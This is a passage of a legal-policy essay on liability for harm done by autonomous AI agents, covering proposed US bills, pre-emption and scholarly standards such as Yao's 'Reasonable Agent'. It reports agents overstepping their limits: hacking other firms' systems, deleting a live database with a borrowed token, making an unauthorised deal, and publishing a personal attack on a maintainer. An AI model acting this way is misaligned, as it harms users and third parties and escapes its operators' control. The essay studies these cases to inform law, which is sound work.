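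The bill also treats users oddly. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, so the man with the gym agent is a deployer. Normally he would not be liable as a developer, because that requires substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it, and giving an incomplete instruction is neither. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. This rule makes sense for a company that sells a foreign developer's agent under its own name. Applied literally, it could also make a private user liable for the design of software that a bankrupt startup built.

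The bill also never defines the "defective condition" needed for strict liability. Its requirement to prove an alternative design refers to claims about careless design. A judge could extend that requirement to strict liability claims or use a consumer expectations test for them instead. The consumer expectations test would be much better for the laptop's owner.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the new rules would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Heyneman could still use it for a deal his agent made in January 2026. Developers could fairly object to being judged under rules that didn't exist when they released the product.

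### Bills about what agents do on their own

Several federal proposals from autumn 2026 respond to cases in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

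Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make agents' operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

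This solves the problem of intent by focusing on the people behind the agent instead. In the fitness case, the user would probably escape liability, because he had no reason to know what the agent would do. The developer's liability would depend on its safeguards. It is doubtful that the bill would cover the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used PocketOS's own valid token. The bill would not affect agents that overspend or that delete files with permission.

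Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a broader bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

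The CLAIM Act could therefore help the neighbour with the ruined furniture. If the heating agent manages 100,000 flats, and sensible settings still lead to 20 burst pipes a year at $6,000 each, the yearly loss is $120,000, or $1.20 per flat. Negligence law leaves that loss with the 20 neighbours, whereas the CLAIM Act would make the developer pay it. The developer could then add $1.20 to each customer's yearly bill. The objection is that the developer would also be paying for damage caused by bad insulation, which it didn't install and can't inspect. It might therefore refuse to serve older buildings.

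The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft about two weeks later. The draft mainly covers the safety of frontier models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a power to block dangerous releases. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

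Liability depends a lot on what "unintended" means. Hacking the booking system is an easy case, since neither the developer nor, presumably, the user intended it. The burst pipe is harder because the landlord did ask for less heating, so the action was intended and only its result wasn't. If the action itself must be unintended, the neighbour gets nothing, however careless or careful the agent was, but if an unintended result is enough, the developer may have to pay for a completion that was reasonable.

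Because the rule covers only third parties, it also leaves out users, who most often suffer when software fills in missing instructions badly. The laptop's owner and Heyneman were both users. The car rental firms in the PocketOS case have a better argument that the rule covers them, but the agent acted on PocketOS's data, and a court might not regard that as an action "against" the firms.

The table compares the main measures. It assumes that each one applied to the case and that the user in the fitness case neither wanted nor expected the hacking.

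| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main rule | Burst pipe: reasonable but harmful | Fitness class: unreasonable but harmless to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | Defendants can't blame the AI's autonomy | Neighbour probably gets nothing | User and developer can blame each other, but not the agent |
| Utah AI Policy Act | In force | Businesses can't blame AI for consumer-law violations | No effect | No effect |
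| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Replaced before its duties began | Reasonable care against discrimination | No effect | No effect |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Did not pass in 2025 | Developer pays non-users if a person's similar act would be wrongful | Neighbour gets nothing | Developer pays |
| California SB 813 (early version) | Held in committee in May 2025 | Certified developers get a defence | Extra protection for the developer | No effect if the loss is only money |
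| AI LEAD Act | In committee | Federal product liability claim | Neighbour probably gets nothing | Developer pays if the court infers a defect |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced | Liability for hacking by agents | No effect | Developer pays if it lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Developer pays third parties even if it took care | Developer probably pays | Developer probably pays |
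| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Developer pays third parties for unintended actions | Depends on what "unintended" means | Developer probably pays |

Nobody gets compensation under any of the liability rules in the table if an unreasonable completion causes no harm, for example because the laptop's photographs turn out to be on another disk.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The White House has argued that existing liability law would do more for safety than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, takes a similar view. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should also intervene if models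 get out of hand. Earlier that year, the White House told Congress in its policy framework not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, Zweifel-Keegan notes.

The administration has gone beyond lawsuits. On 9 October its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty if they didn't. Hashim and colleagues report that it has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

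Relying on existing law leaves any gaps in that law unfilled. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps, especially for model developers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence when there is no agreement on what safety practices are reasonable.

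Other lawyers think existing law can do more. Anat Lior of Drexel University compares an agent to a driverless car that runs a red light, a violation a court can treat as evidence of fault without examining the software. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. Lior's comparison suits the deleted photographs reasonably well, but it's less useful for a $520 plane ticket, because no comparable rule sets how much an agent should spend.

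Weil's point is strongest for hacking and fraud. Most bad completions are hard to sue over mainly because the loss is purely economic or too small to justify a lawsuit, and less because nobody could be liable. Victims may also have other reasons not to sue. The chief executive of Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems an OpenAI agent compromised, says it has no plans to sue, although he worries about agents whose makers face no consequences. A policy that depends on lawsuits has little effect in such cases unless public authorities step in. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its records of the incident.

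### Could Congress override the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. AB 316 is state law, as is most of the negligence and product liability law that victims rely on, so a broad federal statute could remove remedies without replacing them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but it makes them more expensive to defend.

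A June 2026 draft bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the sponsors asking for comments before introducing it. Trump officials had sought pre-emption, but Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

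By December, however, none of the three leading frontier AI bills, including Trahan's revised one, would pre-empt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as a floor rather than a ceiling in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would displace only conflicting state laws and would let states adopt stronger protections.

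The Trump America AI Act, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated in March 2026, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would pre-empt some state AI rules but allow others that give more protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm thinks the bill's exceptions may leave considerable room for general state laws on consumer protection.

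The effect of any future pre-emption clause will depend heavily on its wording. A ban on state laws that target model development might well have blocked Rhode Island's bill, which singled out developers. AB 316 would have had a better chance of surviving, because it applies to anyone who uses AI and doesn't tell developers how to build a model. A clause covering all state laws on harm caused by AI would go much further. It could remove most of the law under which people sue, which would be hard to reconcile with the White House's own preference for lawsuits.

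## Should the law judge the software's own conduct?

Rhode Island's bill would have made a developer pay when its agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it. Under most existing law, courts instead judge the people who designed, sold or instructed the agent. The laptop's owner therefore has to argue about folders and confirmation steps that the developer could have added, although the real complaint is that no sensible assistant would have deleted the photographs. Some scholars want courts to judge the software's conduct more directly, while others would drop the question of reasonableness altogether.

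### Comparing the agent with a person

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) notes that someone injured by a human driver has to prove negligence, but expects suppliers of self-driving cars to be strictly liable for the same injury. This inconsistency would mean heavier liability for a machine even when it is safer than a person, which discourages people from using it.

Abbott would let the supplier prove that its software is safer, on average, than a person doing the same task. If the supplier proves this, the court applies the negligence standard to what the software did rather than to how the supplier designed it. The supplier pays if a reasonable person would have acted differently. The rule covers only tasks that a person could do, so it applies to the software that drives a taxi but not to the taxi's engine.

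A reasonable person asked to free up space on a laptop would look inside the largest folder before deleting it. Under Abbott's rule, the developer would therefore have to pay for the deleted photographs even if it had designed and tested the software extremely well. Abbott meant the rule as a concession to suppliers and admits that it would make it harder for victims to recover damages. But it might help the laptop's owner, because American courts usually require proof of a reasonable alternative design, while Abbott's test requires only proof of what a careful person would have done.

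The developer would first have to show that its agent is safer than a person. Car safety can be measured in crashes per mile, but nobody records how often people delete their own photographs by mistake while tidying up their files. Abbott would not accept a manufacturer's good-faith belief that its product is safe as a substitute for this evidence, because manufacturers would then have less reason to monitor their products after sale.

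The worry about discouraging automation is also weaker for most office tasks. Suppose a technician charges $60 to clean up a laptop and, despite taking care, destroys files worth $5,000 once in 1,000 jobs. An agent costs 10 cents and does the same damage once in 10,000 jobs. Strict liability would add an average of 50 cents per job to the agent's cost and nothing to the technician's. The agent would still cost only 60 cents, so few customers would return to the technician. Abbott's argument matters more when the machine and the person cost about the same.

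Once computers are safer than people, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated version of the car would have stopped within 100 feet, the human driver would be liable for hitting the child, however quickly they reacted. Abbott makes exceptions where automation was unavailable, too expensive or ruled out by other overriding interests.

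Eventually the software would have to match other software, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi with a self-driving Volvo. This comparison would work well for agents, because an expert could give five competing agents the same laptop and the same request, then count how many open the folder before deleting it. Abbott leaves open whether the standard should be the customary, average or safest product. An average would be a poor choice if all five agents had learned the same bad habit from similar training data.

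Karni Chagal-Feferkorn noticed a similar inconsistency in medicine, where a patient may have to sue under different rules depending on whether a doctor or an algorithm made the same wrong diagnosis. Chagal-Feferkorn later proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the differences between human and machine decisions. Software can compare thousands of photographs with a backup in minutes, so a developer shouldn't escape liability just because a person would have found the task too tedious. But an agent that can read only file names would not recognise the children in the pictures, as a relative would.

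Jurors have little idea of what a careful algorithm does, though they have some idea of how a careful person acts. Tests on competing agents could help them if experts reproduce the conditions in which the original agent acted.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain already has a statute that compares software with people. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The standard was familiar because British law defines dangerous and careless driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver.

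Under the Act, the person in charge of a car also generally commits no offence through the way it drives while an authorised feature is driving. The company behind the feature is accountable to the regulator instead. The person in charge still has other duties, such as taking back control when the car properly signals them to.

Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a victim can get compensation without proving that the software drove worse than a careful driver would. The insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible.

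A standard for a whole fleet can also miss a terrible individual act. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe an October 2023 accident involving a Cruise self-driving car. The car's sensors tracked a pedestrian, but after the collision the software failed to recognise that she was trapped underneath. The car then pulled over, its default manoeuvre, and dragged her along the road. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, so cars with that default might be safer than human drivers overall, but a careful driver who had just hit somebody would have stopped and looked.

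A similar licence for clean-up agents would need a measure of how a careful, competent person tidies a laptop. Tidying a laptop has no equivalent of the test, published code and decades of accident records that exist for driving. A regulator could start with narrower tasks, such as deleting files or buying plane tickets, but a general-purpose agent does thousands of tasks, and most will never have a useful human benchmark.

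### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. If software has no intentions, companies might escape those rules by using it instead of people. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by applying objective standards, or by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.

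They see little reason to be more lenient with software, because a program has no liberty of its own to protect. Courts sometimes require proof of a guilty state of mind because people might otherwise be afraid to speak or act freely. For example, the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant had some understanding of the threatening nature of the words.

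Their main principle is that replacing a human agent with software shouldn't reduce a person's duty of care. A company that uses software to manage a client's money would owe the same high standard of care as a human manager. In contract law, users could not object that they didn't know what their agent was doing.

Heyneman would therefore probably owe the organisers the 24,000 francs. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, he could try to recover the money from Shortwave, because a company that hosts a program would have to make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances, and asking an agent to arrange a talk is an ordinary use. But making Heyneman liable to the organisers treats him worse than agency law would if a human assistant had made the same deal without actual or apparent authority. The organisers can't sue a program, which is a reason to let them claim from the company that supplied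 it instead of from Heyneman.

Despite their title, Ayres and Balkin often judge the design rather than the individual act. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the chatbot to a defective product, not to a careless journalist. For copyright, they suggest a safe harbour for companies that take reasonable steps to reduce copying, even if some still happens. A similar rule for clean-up agents could protect any developer that included a folder for recovering deleted files and tested it. Developers would know what to build, but the occasional owner who still lost photographs would get no compensation.

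### Judging the architecture

Yao would first ask what kind of interaction led to the harm, but would also look at how developers build agents. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people act jointly when their plans fit together, they respond to one another and they share knowledge of what they are doing. Software doesn't share a plan in this sense, but it can behave as if it did, and users may supervise it less as a result.

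Yao would have a court classify the harmful step by putting four questions to the log:

1. Does the log contain a goal set by a person?
2. Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act, as a means to an end?
3. Was the act within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party, without confirmation?

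| | Davos | PocketOS | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Arrange a talk | Do a routine job in staging | Free up space |
| Connection to the harmful act | Yes, sponsorship can lead to a talk | Arguable, through the login problem | Yes, deletion frees space |
| Within permissions? | Unclear | The token allowed it, but nobody had provided it for this job | Probably |
| High-risk and unconfirmed? | Yes | Yes, on Crane's account | Yes |

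Yao compares the agent to an *independent contractor* when its act served the user's goal but the user hadn't authorised it. A customer who hires a roofing firm chooses the result but leaves the methods to the firm, and usually isn't liable if the firm carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour. Heyneman similarly asked for a speaking slot and left the agent to choose how to get it. Yao would therefore tend to hold the developer or deployer responsible for an unapproved sponsorship, unless Heyneman had knowingly given the agent broad authority to make contracts.

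For cases where an agent pursues a new goal of its own, Yao turns to the law on employees. A delivery driver who stops for coffee has made a *detour*, and the employer usually remains liable for the driver's accidents. A driver who abandons the route to visit a friend in another city is on a *frolic*, and the employer usually isn't liable. When an agent abandons its user's goal, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

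Neither comparison fits agency law very well. The contractor rule mainly concerns injuries to third parties, not contracts. Lawyers and estate agents are often independent contractors, but they can still bind their clients to deals they have authority to make. Whether Heyneman owes the sponsorship money should therefore depend on the agent's authority, not on who chose its methods.

The frolic rule usually depends on whether the employee was still trying to serve the employer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival company's bus, although his employer had forbidden drivers to do this. The employer was liable anyway because the driver was trying to win business for the company. On that reasoning, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was not on a frolic, because it did so to fix a problem with its assigned task.

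Both rules also assume that the victim can sue the contractor or the employee, but a victim can't sue software. Yao would have the victim sue the developer instead, which requires a separate argument about design. A simpler reason to release the user from liability in many of these cases is that someone who gave an ordinary instruction and had no chance to stop the harmful act probably wasn't careless.

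### The four duties

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful than the analogies, because it specifies what developers should build. It has four parts:

- **Confirmation.** The agent needs a confirmation step before any high-risk act. A user can waive this, but only with an informed and specific choice that suits the risk.
- **Transparency.** The agent must show its sources and how uncertain it is. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
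- **Grounding.** The agent must check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal. It could have its permissions renewed, stop after a set number of actions or submit its work to a separate evaluator.
- **Logging.** The developer or deployer must keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, a court could presume that they would have favoured the claimant.

In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to people and write a blog, and didn't review the post. Requiring confirmation before publication could have prevented the attack. A grounding check might have caught it earlier by comparing the draft with the goal of fixing software.

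Yao prefers these features to a test of the agent's output because a court can check for them without much expertise in machine learning. But an agent can have all four and still choose badly. Suppose a user who is going to a conference in Portland, Oregon, approves "a return flight to Portland for under $500", and the agent buys a ticket to Portland, Maine. The agent made this mistake even though it asked for approval, explained its plan and kept a log.

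Yao could answer that the confirmation request was too vague and should have named the airport. That is a good answer, but it requires the court to decide which details the agent should have included, not just check whether a confirmation step exists. To decide that, the court has to examine the choice the agent was about to make.

The list of high-risk acts could also produce too many confirmation requests. Nearly every message affects a third party, so Heyneman's agent might have needed approval for each text it sent that evening. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to these requests and calls for experiments.

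### Using the agent's records to judge its makers

A court could also examine the software's conduct for evidence of what people did wrong. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) argues that courts can settle questions of fault more simply by letting the robot "speak for itself". The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't ordinarily happen otherwise. A Victorian court applied the rule when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Casey thinks accident victims don't need a drastic new system of liability.

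Mukherjee and Chang offer a more detailed method, which they call Operational Agency. They suggest examining three things:

- The goals built into the system, as evidence of what its makers intended. A system rewarded for getting around copyright protection suggests deliberate infringement, while one told to maximise engagement at any cost may suggest recklessness or negligence.
- The system's predictions, as evidence of what its makers could have foreseen. These include warnings and risk scores in its logs.
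- Its safeguards, as evidence of how much care its makers took.

PocketOS's lawyers would ask whether training had rewarded the agent for finishing jobs without stopping, whether the agent recorded any sign before the deletion that the volume might hold live data, and what would have happened if it had. If the log contained such a warning and the software had no way to act on it, that would be good evidence against the developer. Some of these questions also concern Railway, whose interface carried out the deletion.

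The developer could object that a warning produced seconds before a deletion doesn't prove what its engineers knew when they designed the agent, but the engineers could have built the agent to stop when a warning appears. Mukherjee and Chang are less convincing when they treat everything in a model's training data as something its developer should have foreseen. A large model's training data describes almost every kind of accident, so this would make nearly everything foreseeable.

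Relying on recorded warnings could also encourage developers to record fewer of them. Yao's presumption against a company with missing logs would help, but a court would have to know what a complete log contains. A complete log still wouldn't settle the whole case, because Mukherjee and Chang leave proof of causation and the amount of the loss to other rules.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's act as intentional for a particular purpose. They keep that question separate from whether the system has any legal status. The factors could matter under a hacking law that requires intent, but they would add little to the laptop case, where the owner complains of carelessness.

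None of these proposals would make the software itself pay. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission didn't adopt the idea. Software with legal personality would have only the money its makers gave it, and they could use its legal status to shield themselves from claims.

Mukherjee and Chang mention a Roman arrangement that offers a better model for spending limits. A master could let an enslaved person trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If the master had ordered a deal, creditors could claim the whole debt from him. Otherwise, he was liable for business connected with the fund only up to the fund's value. Under a similar rule, a user who gave an agent a budget of 2,000 francs would owe no more than that on a deal they hadn't approved. The rule would be fair to sellers only if they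 could check the budget first.

### Strict liability without the reasonableness test

Strict liability would spare victims much of this argument. In a 2014 proposal that Yao discusses, David Vladeck favoured it because autonomous machines may have no identifiable principal. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that the law should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for the resulting harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophe, though, and it would be hard to call booking a flight abnormally dangerous.

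The economic argument applies to ordinary losses too. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how often they do it. Under negligence law, a company that has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to do the risky activity less often.

Suppose *b* is the benefit of one job, *c* is the cost of doing it with reasonable care, *p* is the remaining chance of an accident and *L* is the loss to outsiders. Under negligence, the job is worth doing for the company and its customer whenever *b* > *c*. Under strict liability, it is worth doing only when

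*b* > *c* + *p* × *L*.

Suppose customers run a million coding-agent jobs a year on live systems instead of staging copies. After the cost of reasonable care, working live saves them $3 on each of 900,000 routine jobs and $20 on each of 100,000 urgent repairs. Despite that care, one job in 10,000 goes wrong and costs outside businesses, such as the car rental firms, $50,000, which is an expected loss of $5 per job.

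| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done on live systems | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Savings to customers | $4.7 million | $2 million |
| Losses to outsiders | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Overall result | $0.3 million loss | $1.5 million gain |

Strict liability adds $5 to the price of each live job, so customers move routine work to staging and still pay for urgent repairs. A court could achieve the same result under negligence law by deciding that using live systems for routine jobs was careless. But the court would have to know what each job was worth, while under strict liability customers compare that worth with the price themselves.

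The argument is strongest for outsiders like the rental firms. Users who know the risk can already decide whether an agent is worth using. Most users don't know it, though, and a higher price would make them aware of it when a page of warnings might not.

Herbosch supports putting most of the responsibility on developers because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply and spread the cost through their prices. But he also notes that a developer may not earn all the benefits of its early products, because later products improve on them. Making developers pay for every accident could therefore delay useful technology. A government could offset this with research grants or tax relief, which Abbott lists among other ways to encourage automation. It seems fairer for taxpayers to fund a public benefit than for a rental firm to fund it through lost bookings.

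Under strict liability, a court must still decide whether the user suffered a loss. Deleted photographs are easy to recognise as a loss, but a user who receives a $520 refundable ticket has received something of value. Whether they have lost $210, $130 or nothing depends on whether the agent should have bought the $310 ticket, the $390 ticket or the one it did. Measuring the loss therefore still requires the court to decide which default was reasonable.

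Insurance spreads losses across many customers and can pay victims when a small developer can't. Yao notes that the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Lior, who has written about a "virtuous cycle" between insurance and tort law, sees insurance as spreading risk and liability as shaping incentives. Insurers could charge less for agents with good confirmation steps and logs, which would reward safer defaults before any accident.

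The risk is hard to price because one update can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent at once. If a million laptops each run one job with a clean-up agent that destroys files in one job out of 100,000, an insurer can expect about ten claims. An update that raises the rate to one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 claims. Car insurers rarely face this problem, because human drivers don't all become worse at the same time. An insurer would probably want to test each update or cap its total payments.

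### What a workable rule would specify

A reasonable defaults rule would first have to state whose act the court is judging. The clearest answer is to judge how the agent filled in the missing instructions, then make the developer or deployer pay if the result was unreasonable. Whether the user was careless, for example by withholding an important fact, would be a separate question. The rule would also have to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. If a travel company wrote instructions for the agent to prefer expensive hotels, the travel company should pay rather than the company that trained the model.

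A court could compare the software with a careful person who has the same instruction and information, and who can also check thousands of files as quickly as the software can. This standard accounts for the information the agent has about a particular user, and it doesn't excuse skipping a check that only a human would find tedious. Tests on competing agents could show which checks were practical, but a court should still be able to find that all of those agents were careless. Where careful people would choose differently, such as on whether to accept a long layover, the rule should accept any sensible choice.

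A chain of actions can contain several decisions, so it matters which moment a court examines. As in agency law, the court should judge each choice by what the agent could have known at the time. It should also look for the first unreasonable step, not just the last one. In the PocketOS case, the first unreasonable step may have been using a token from an unrelated file, which the agent did before choosing what to delete. This approach would still allow a separate claim that the developer released a dangerous design months earlier.

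The record would need to include the instruction, the files and messages the agent opened, the permissions it had, any approvals and the exact version of the model. An explanation the model generates afterwards shouldn't replace any of these. The company that controls the record should have to keep it long enough for a user to notice the damage, with limits on who can read the private material in it. If the company can't produce the record in the laptop case, the court could presume that the agent never opened the photo folder unless the company proves that it did.
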